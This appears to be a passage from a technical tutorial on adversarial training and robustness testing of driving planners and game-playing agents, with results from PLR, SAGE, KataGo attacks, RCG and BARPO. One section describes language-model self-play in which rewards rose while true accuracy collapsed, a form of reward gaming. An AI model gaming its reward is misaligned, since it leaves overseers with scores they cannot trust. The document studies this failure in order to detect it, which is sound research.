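The highest-scoring scenario has rank 1, and a scenario's age is the time since it was last used. Mediratta and colleagues ran ACCEL in mazes with a store of 4,000 scenarios, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. With these settings, rank alone gives the top scenario about 44% of the draws.

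The age term matters because stored scores go out of date. When the planner in the driving game slows to 5 m/s, its regret at the 8 m cut-in falls to zero, and that scenario drops to the bottom of the ranking. The stored score stays at zero even if the planner later speeds up. Only the age term guarantees the scenario another run, which restores its score.

Jiang and colleagues found that PLR works better if the planner trains only on scenarios from the store. New random scenarios still run, but only to receive a score. In car racing, this version did significantly better than the original on the Formula 1 circuits, with half as many planner updates. At an equilibrium, the original's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest possible by up to

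$$2\,(B^+-B^-)(1-p),$$

where returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺ and p is the share of episodes that replay stored scenarios. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on stored scenarios removes this term, though the proof still assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

Replay also works with a trained generator. Jiang and colleagues created REPAIRED by giving each of PAIRED's planners its own store. REPAIRED beat PAIRED in mazes and car racing, and its tracks kept more of their complexity, but it did worse on the Formula 1 circuits than training on random tracks. On the four-legged robots, PLR clearly beat training on random terrain for Go1 and Barkour, but not for the other three robots. Methods with a store spent a fifth to a quarter of their simulation steps on scoring.

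Mixing in ordinary scenarios is simpler than keeping a store of hard cases, and it protects everyday skills that those cases may not cover. It also shifts training from worst-case towards average performance, which is why Jiang and colleagues, on theoretical grounds, advise against training on unselected scenarios. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a car that spends most of its time in ordinary traffic.

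SAGE combines ordinary traffic with a gradual rise in difficulty. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* fine-tunes two copies of a traffic model, one mainly for danger and the other mainly for realism, and blends their weights:

$$\psi(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\psi_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\psi_{\text{danger}}.$$

The generator needs no retraining when λ changes. The curriculum has two parts:

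- **Intensity.** The weight on danger rises from 0.5 to 1.0 during training. Against recorded drives that can't react, SAGE's attacks cause a collision in 50% of scenes at a weight of 0.5 and 76% at 1.0.
- **Frequency.** The chance that an episode contains an attack rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point. If the rise is linear, about 70% of all episodes contain an attack, and one in ten is still ordinary at the end.

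### The planner avoids failure by hardly moving

SAGE's experiments also illustrate a failure that a crash rate alone would hide. They trained planners on 300 recorded scenes and tested them on 70 others, both as recorded and with SAGE's strongest attacks:

| Planner trained with | Crash rate, recorded | Route completed, recorded | Average speed, recorded | Crash rate, attacked | Route completed, attacked |
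| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 9.27 | 31% | 69% |
| CAT attacks | 18% | 67% | 7.21 | 37% | 58% |
| Hand-written attacks | 13% | 63% | 6.00 | 33% | 50% |
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 9.03 | 44% | 62% |

In recorded traffic, the planner trained on hand-written attacks had the lowest crash rate, so it would have ranked first on crashes alone. But it also drove a third more slowly than the planner trained without attacks, and completed less of its route.

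An empty road is a good test of whether the planner has become too cautious, because there is no danger there to explain slow driving. The reward should be checked first, since a large crash penalty with little credit for progress favours standing still. If the reward is sound, it may help to use fewer or milder attacks, include more ordinary traffic, or use a generator that maximises regret.

SAGE's planner was both faster and safer than the one trained on recordings alone, so adversarial training doesn't have to cause overcaution. How much the curriculum contributed is unclear, because the published ablations change how the generator learns, and none removes the curriculum while keeping the generator.

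### The planner beats only its current opponent

A planner can do well against its own generator by learning that generator's habits. The same paper tested each planner against two other generators. Crash rates were:

| Planner trained with | CAT attacks | Hand-written attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT attacks | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% |

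The planner trained on CAT attacks and the planner trained on hand-written attacks each had the lowest crash rate against the kind of attack it had trained on. The CAT planner's crash rate rose by nine points against hand-written attacks. SAGE's planner came second in both columns, and its crash rate in the first column differed from the CAT planner's by less than one scene out of 70.

The obvious repair is more variety during training, either from several generators or from one generator at several strengths. The SAGE paper credits its planner's steadier results to the wide range of intensities in the curriculum, which is plausible, but the same ablation is missing. At least one generator should stay out of training so that the operator can still detect overfitting.

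### When a language model writes its own tasks

Language models can fail in the same game, and an average score may not show it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model of about 4 billion parameters as both task writer and solver. The task writer produced short Python programs and received a higher reward when the solver failed to predict what they would print. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy on test programs rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards, including those that checked answers against the program's real output. When the filter let through 40% of the programs it would have rejected, accuracy on the main task was 0.4%, yet the average over a wider set of tests was 33%, slightly above where it had started. The earliest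 warning came from solvers rewarded for agreement among their own answers. When the filter let through only 5% of the programs it would have rejected, the gap between that reward and true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed.

Repetition is also harder to detect in text. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the task writer's useful variety stagnates early and that standard measures based on wording do not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) measures variety by the reasoning skills that a question requires. Its models kept improving for five rounds, whereas the earlier R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three. In driving, too, a hundred cut-ins with different paths may all require the same braking manoeuvre, so recording what the planner had to do is more informative than counting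 distinct paths.

Freezing the task writer can help locate the cause of a failure. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model's entropy stayed higher when only the solver role was trained, probably because training both roles puts twice the pressure on the same weights. This explanation wouldn't apply to a generator and planner that share no weights.

### Signs, tests and repairs

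| Sign | Likely cause | Confirming test | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator's entropy falls early | Too little exploration | Score random scenarios with the generator's reward | Entropy bonus, or random edits |
| Scenarios get easier while the antagonist stays ahead | One planner is stuck | Run both planners on simple fixed scenarios | Entropy bonus first, then one-way imitation |
| Return stays at the floor | Scenarios are unsolvable or too hard too early | Train on easy scenarios, then run an expert in the hard ones | Solvability filter, or difficulty that rises with success |
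| Returns swing | Cycling | Freeze the generator, then test against saved ones | Shorter phases, or a varied population |
| Old scenarios cause failures again | Forgetting | Run an old planner in them | Replay by score and age, plus ordinary scenarios |
| Crashes and speed fall together | Overcaution | Drive on an empty road | More reward for progress, or milder attacks |
| Planner does well only against its own generator | Overfitting | Test with other generators | Several generators or strengths |
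| Reward rises but true success doesn't | Faulty tasks or a faulty reward | Check outcomes independently on the main task | Filter the tasks, or correct the reward |

An operator needs these quantities in the log to make the diagnosis:

- the planner's return on the current generator's scenarios, on ordinary scenarios and on a fixed hard set
- the returns of the protagonist and the antagonist separately, not just their difference
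- the entropy of the generator and of the planner
- the difficulty of the scenarios, such as the number of walls or the sharpness of bends, and the manoeuvres they require
- the share of scenarios that an expert can solve, and the share that the planner always or never solves
- crash rate, average speed and route completion together
- the age and latest score of each stored scenario
- the critic's error on fresh simulator runs
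- results from each random seed, since an average can hide a run that never learned
- regular saved copies of both networks, without which most of these tests are impossible

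## Testing whether the planner has become robust

A high return during training may mean that the planner is strong or that the generator is weak. In the driving game, a planner at 20 m/s gets the highest possible return, 1, while the generator stays at the 50 m cut-in. A planner at 5 m/s gets 0.25 there. But the faster planner would crash if the cut-in were at 8 m or 20 m, and the slower one wouldn't. To find out whether a high return reflects a strong planner, a tester has to freeze the planner and run it in scenarios that its own generator didn't choose.

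### Exploitability

The exploitability of a frozen planner is the gain available to an opponent that trains specifically against it. If the planner θ finished training against generator ψ, a new best response gains

$$J(\theta,\psi)-\min_{\psi'}J(\theta,\psi').$$

With regret as the payoff, the planner at 20 m/s has a regret of 0 at 50 m and 1.5 at 20 m, so the new generator gains 1.5. This figure depends on how good the old generator was. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead compare a player's worst case with the value of the game at equilibrium. The equilibrium regret in the driving game is 0.52, so the planner's shortfall is 0.23 at 5 m/s, 0.73 at 10 m/s and 0.98 at 20 m/s. Nobody knows the equilibrium value of a large game, but it cancels when one adds the shortfalls of both players:

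$$\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\psi)-\min_{\psi'}J(\theta,\psi').$$

The minimum covers every permitted generator, while a real search tries only some of them. If the search ends at ψ̂, then J(θ, ψ̂) can't be below the minimum, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on exploitability. A large gain proves that the planner has a weakness, but a small one may just mean that the search was poor.

Timbers and colleagues measured how loose this bound can be by training best responses against players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. In two small games, the learned responses recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of that exploitability. In a much larger poker game, they recovered only 69% against a player that always calls, while an older search with a hand-written poker rule recovered 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned response recovered 99% and the older search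 65%. Running more than one kind of search and keeping the strongest result is therefore worthwhile.

Results against a fixed opponent are a poor substitute for results against a best response. In a simplified poker game, a program designed to approach equilibrium play beat a player trained by reinforcement learning by 0.72 points per game. An exact best response would have won about 2.4 points per game against the same player. The trained player was slightly more exploitable than random play.

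### A grid over the scenario's parameters

If a scenario has only a few parameters, a grid is the best place to start because it doesn't depend on a search. The largest grids that Tanabe and colleagues used for M2TD3 took 30,000 episodes per planner.

A planner that passes a grid test can cope at every grid point, and probably between them if its return changes gradually. In the driving game the return jumps, so a grid of 2, 8, 20 and 50 m would show only that a planner at 10 m/s starts to crash somewhere between 20 m and 8 m. A grid also misses the effects of anything the designer held constant, and it quickly becomes too large. With 20 parameters, even two values of each make over a million combinations. The worst few combinations need rerunning with new random seeds, because picking the lowest results makes those combinations look harder than they are, as it does with a critic's lowest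 predictions.

### A new generator against the frozen planner

When a grid is impractical, the tester can train a new generator. This usually takes less compute than the original game because the planner no longer changes. In *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains players for games with hidden information, each best response gets a tenth as many training steps as the longest-trained player it has to exploit. A careful test has several parts:

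- **Limits.** The new generator keeps the old limits on scenarios, and a failure counts only if an expert or another planner can survive the same scenario.
- **Starting points.** Some searches start from the last training generator and others from random weights.
- **Variety.** *NashDreamer* keeps the strongest of ten runs, and *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) the strongest of three responses trained by different methods. The winner then needs new test episodes, as the worst points on a grid do.
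- **A check on the search.** The new generator should do at least as much damage as the one the planner trained with. If it doesn't, the search fell short.
- **Compute.** A chess player that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, as Timbers and colleagues point out. The amount of training needed to beat each one separates them.

The same search should also succeed against a planner that is known to be weak. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), best-response agents won about one point per round from an early version of a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and less from later versions. The decline is more convincing because the agents had already beaten the early version. Even so, a pass means only that searches of this kind and size found no weaknesses.

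### How far the search fell short

*Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) expresses the check on the search as an inequality. The generator sets a hidden condition once, before the episode starts. In the experiments, this condition is the ship layout in a game of Battleship, and the planner fires at squares until it has sunk every ship.

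Let D be the planner's average number of shots on the new generator's layouts minus its average on random layouts. The generator was free to propose random layouts, so D can't be negative for an exact best response. If the generator is within ε shots of the best response, then

$$D \ge -\varepsilon.$$

A D of −2 would mean that a better generator could make the planner lose at least two more shots. A positive D puts no upper limit on what a better generator could gain, because nobody can observe ε.

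The tester has to estimate D from a finite number of games. If no game lasts more than T shots, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is wrong by at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_1}}+T\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_2}},$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of games on the two kinds of layout. Ahuja used 50 and 100. For a board of 100 squares and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 36 shots, while the estimates of D ranged from −2.2 to 3.2. Settling the sign of a three-shot difference this way would take roughly 9,700 games of each kind. Ahuja accordingly treats the bound as a sanity check.

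The estimate was negative in four of nine rounds, so the trained generator may have been proposing layouts easier than random ones. In one run, training the generator four times as much raised the first estimate from −1.4 to 0.1. This is consistent with too little training earlier, but a single change of 1.5 shots could easily be noise.

### Go programs that beat every known attacker

The most thorough test with newly trained opponents comes from the board game Go. Programs far stronger than any human had lost to an opponent trained specifically against them, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo, the leading open-source program, could be trained to resist such opponents.

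KataGo's developers added positions from the known attack to its training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and it beat the new version in 92% of games.

They also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, much as RARL does. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers. But an attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps of search per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the defence had made this attack harder. The ninth attacker in the series, trained with 26% of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

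In this experiment, weak generators also made a planner look strong. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the defenders they trained on. The ninth attacker then beat those defenders as well, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had simply got stuck.

Later work has improved the defence without repeating the hardest test, which is to train a new attacker against the improved network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues added transformer blocks, which relate distant parts of the board, to a standard Go network. The share of games lost to the original attacker fell from 70% to 24% over 720 games. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker, but Tseng and colleagues had earlier trained one against a network built entirely on transformers, and that network lost 78% of games to it.

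The same thing happened with a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point by 96%, but a new attacker found another weak point.

These attackers choose among a vast number of possible moves or errors. A generator that sets three physical constants has a much smaller space to search, and a grid can cover most of it. Go is probably the better guide for a generator that draws whole traffic paths.

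### Cross-evaluation

Training new generators takes a lot of compute, so most papers reuse existing ones. In cross-evaluation, every planner faces every generator, including some that it never trained with. The table below is invented. It gives the percentage of scenarios that each planner completes safely:

| Planner trained with (invented data) | Ordinary traffic | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C, not used in training |
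| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 90 | 52 | 60 | 55 |
| Generator A | 89 | 85 | 62 | 56 |
| Generator B | 81 | 70 | 78 | 69 |
| Generators A and B | 88 | 80 | 77 | 73 |
| Expert with full information | 99 | 96 | 97 | 80 |

- **No adversary.** This is the baseline. All three generators are a real challenge, lowering success by 30 to 38 points.
- **Generator A.** The planner gains 33 points against A but only two against B and one against C, so it has mostly learned A's habits. Its training curve would show the 85%, the best result of any trained planner under attack.
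- **Generator B.** The gains of 18, 18 and 14 points carry over to all three generators. But success in ordinary traffic falls by nine points, so the tester should check whether the planner has become too cautious.
- **Generators A and B.** This planner gives up five points against A compared with the specialist. In return it has the best result against C and loses only two points in ordinary traffic. It is the one to choose.
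- **Expert.** Even with full information, the expert fails in 20% of C's scenarios. Some of these may be unsolvable, so 73% is a better result than it looks.

With 100 scenarios per cell, each figure has a standard error of up to five points, so the one-point gain against C means nothing.

A good row means that the planner's skill carries over to unfamiliar generators, as it did for ADV-0 in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. But none of the three generators was trained against the finished planner, and Seyam and colleagues found that attacks made for one planner can be much weaker against another. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a Pokémon-playing agent that performed reasonably well against fixed opponents but did worse against one that could see its strategy and respond.

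Varying a generator's strength can also extend the table. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tests a fine-tuned driving policy on held-out scenes, first at the original attack intensity and then at double that.

### Recorded scenarios

All the generators in a cross-evaluation may miss the same kinds of scenario, especially if they start from the same traffic model. Testing the planner on difficult scenarios from real recordings that were kept out of training helps to check for this. Good results on those scenarios are evidence that the planner has learned something about traffic rather than about the generators.

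A test on 100 scenarios gives little information about rare events. A planner that crashes in 3% of such scenarios still has about a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a crash. Also, in many tests the other cars replay their recorded paths without reacting, so a planner that brakes sensibly may be hit from behind.

### RCG: seven test settings

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines cross-evaluation with recorded scenarios. Its method, Real-world Crash Grounding, chooses which path another car should take. A pretrained traffic model proposes 32 paths. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the planner's recent drives and picks the one that most resembles unsafe driving. It measures this resemblance with a network trained on ordinary driving and refined with 385 paths from about 144 filmed accidents.

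They built RCG into two existing generators. CAT fixes the other car's path in advance, while SEAL lets the car react. They trained planners on 400 recorded scenarios with four random seeds per method, then tested them on 100 ordinary scenarios, 100 harder ones, and five adversarial versions of the ordinary ones. GOOSE, another rival generator, uses reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in per cent:

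| Planner trained with | Ordinary | Hard | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL | CAT-RCG | SEAL-RCG | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 49.8 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| GOOSE | 43.5 | 23.0 | 36.3 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| CAT | 50.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| CAT-RCG | 52.2 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
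| SEAL | 54.5 | 36.5 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| SEAL-RCG | 55.5 | 36.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 42.8 |

RCG did as well as or better than the generator it modified in every column. The reported average improvement of 9.2% is relative and amounts to three or four percentage points. Results varied between seeds, by up to ten points in the hard scenarios. Only one of the 14 comparisons between an RCG version and its original shows a gain of more than twice its standard error. The consistency across columns is encouraging, but the columns are not independent, since the same four planners produce each row and six of the seven columns use the same 100 scenes.

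The planners show no sign of overfitting to their own generator. The CAT planner, for example, did slightly worse against CAT's attacks than the SEAL planner. Still, CAT, SEAL and both RCG versions all choose from the same traffic model's proposals, so a weakness outside that model's range could go unnoticed.

Every planner failed about half of the ordinary scenarios, although replaying the human driver's path succeeds in all of them. Some planners are more robust than others, but none drives competently. Averaged over all seven settings, training with CAT cut the crash rate from 39.0% to 28.5% but raised the share of runs that left the road from 24.9% to 34.7%, so overall success barely changed. RCG's gains came almost entirely from keeping the planner on the road.

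RCG's attacks were milder than the originals. The tested planners survived 32% of CAT's attacks and 39% of CAT-RCG's, but training on the milder attacks produced the better planner.

### What robustness costs

The last test compares the planner on its normal task, such as ordinary driving, with a planner that had the same amount of training but no adversary. Speed and completion matter here as much as crashes. Adversarial training can make ordinary driving worse, but in the RCG experiments every adversarial method except GOOSE slightly improved it, perhaps because the planners still had so much to learn.

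Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, found a much larger cost on simulated robots. Their adversary slightly distorts what the robot observes and leaves the scenario itself alone. They trained 17 planners per method and reported the median one. The table gives its return without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks:

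| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Worst-case training, no attack | Worst-case training, attacked | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

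Worst-case training reduced the normal return by between a third and nearly three quarters. Li and colleagues argue that robustness doesn't require this loss. In their theory, the distortions are too small to change which action is best, so one policy is optimal both with and without an attack. That policy is hard to find because the strongest adversary lowers the return of fragile policies so sharply that it blocks gradient steps from reaching better ones. In a small example, about a third of starting points led to a poor policy from which training couldn't escape.

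BARPO combines ordinary training with training against a gentler adversary, which tries to change the planner's actions as much as possible instead of minimising its return. The gentler adversary alone raised the normal return by 75% to 156% over worst-case training, and the full method recovered most or all of the normal return that worst-case training had lost. Some earlier methods that also mix in ordinary training had similar normal returns, so BARPO's advantage over them is clearer when the planner is under attack.

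Better training can remove only the part of the loss that comes from poor optimisation. The argument that one policy is best in both cases fails when the generator changes something that the planner can't observe but that affects the best action. In the driving game, a planner that drives at 5 m/s gives up 0.75 when the other car cuts in at 50 m, in order to avoid a crash when it cuts in at 8 m. No training method can recover that loss while the planner has to choose its speed before seeing the other car, but a sensor that detected the car in time could recover all of it.

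When some loss of performance is unavoidable, the mix of training scenarios determines which scenarios it affects. After training on random layouts alone, Ahuja's Battleship planners needed 90.0 shots on random layouts and 100.3 on spread-out ones. These figures were 91.3 and 94.5 after training on a fixed mixture of layouts, and 93.3 and 84.4 after training on alternating blocks of random and spread-out layouts. The 100.3 can't be quite right, since it exceeds the reported average for the worst tenth of the same games, but the direction is clear. Whether saving about 16 shots in the hard case is worth 3.3 extra shots in the usual one depends on how often the hard case occurs and how serious a failure there would be.
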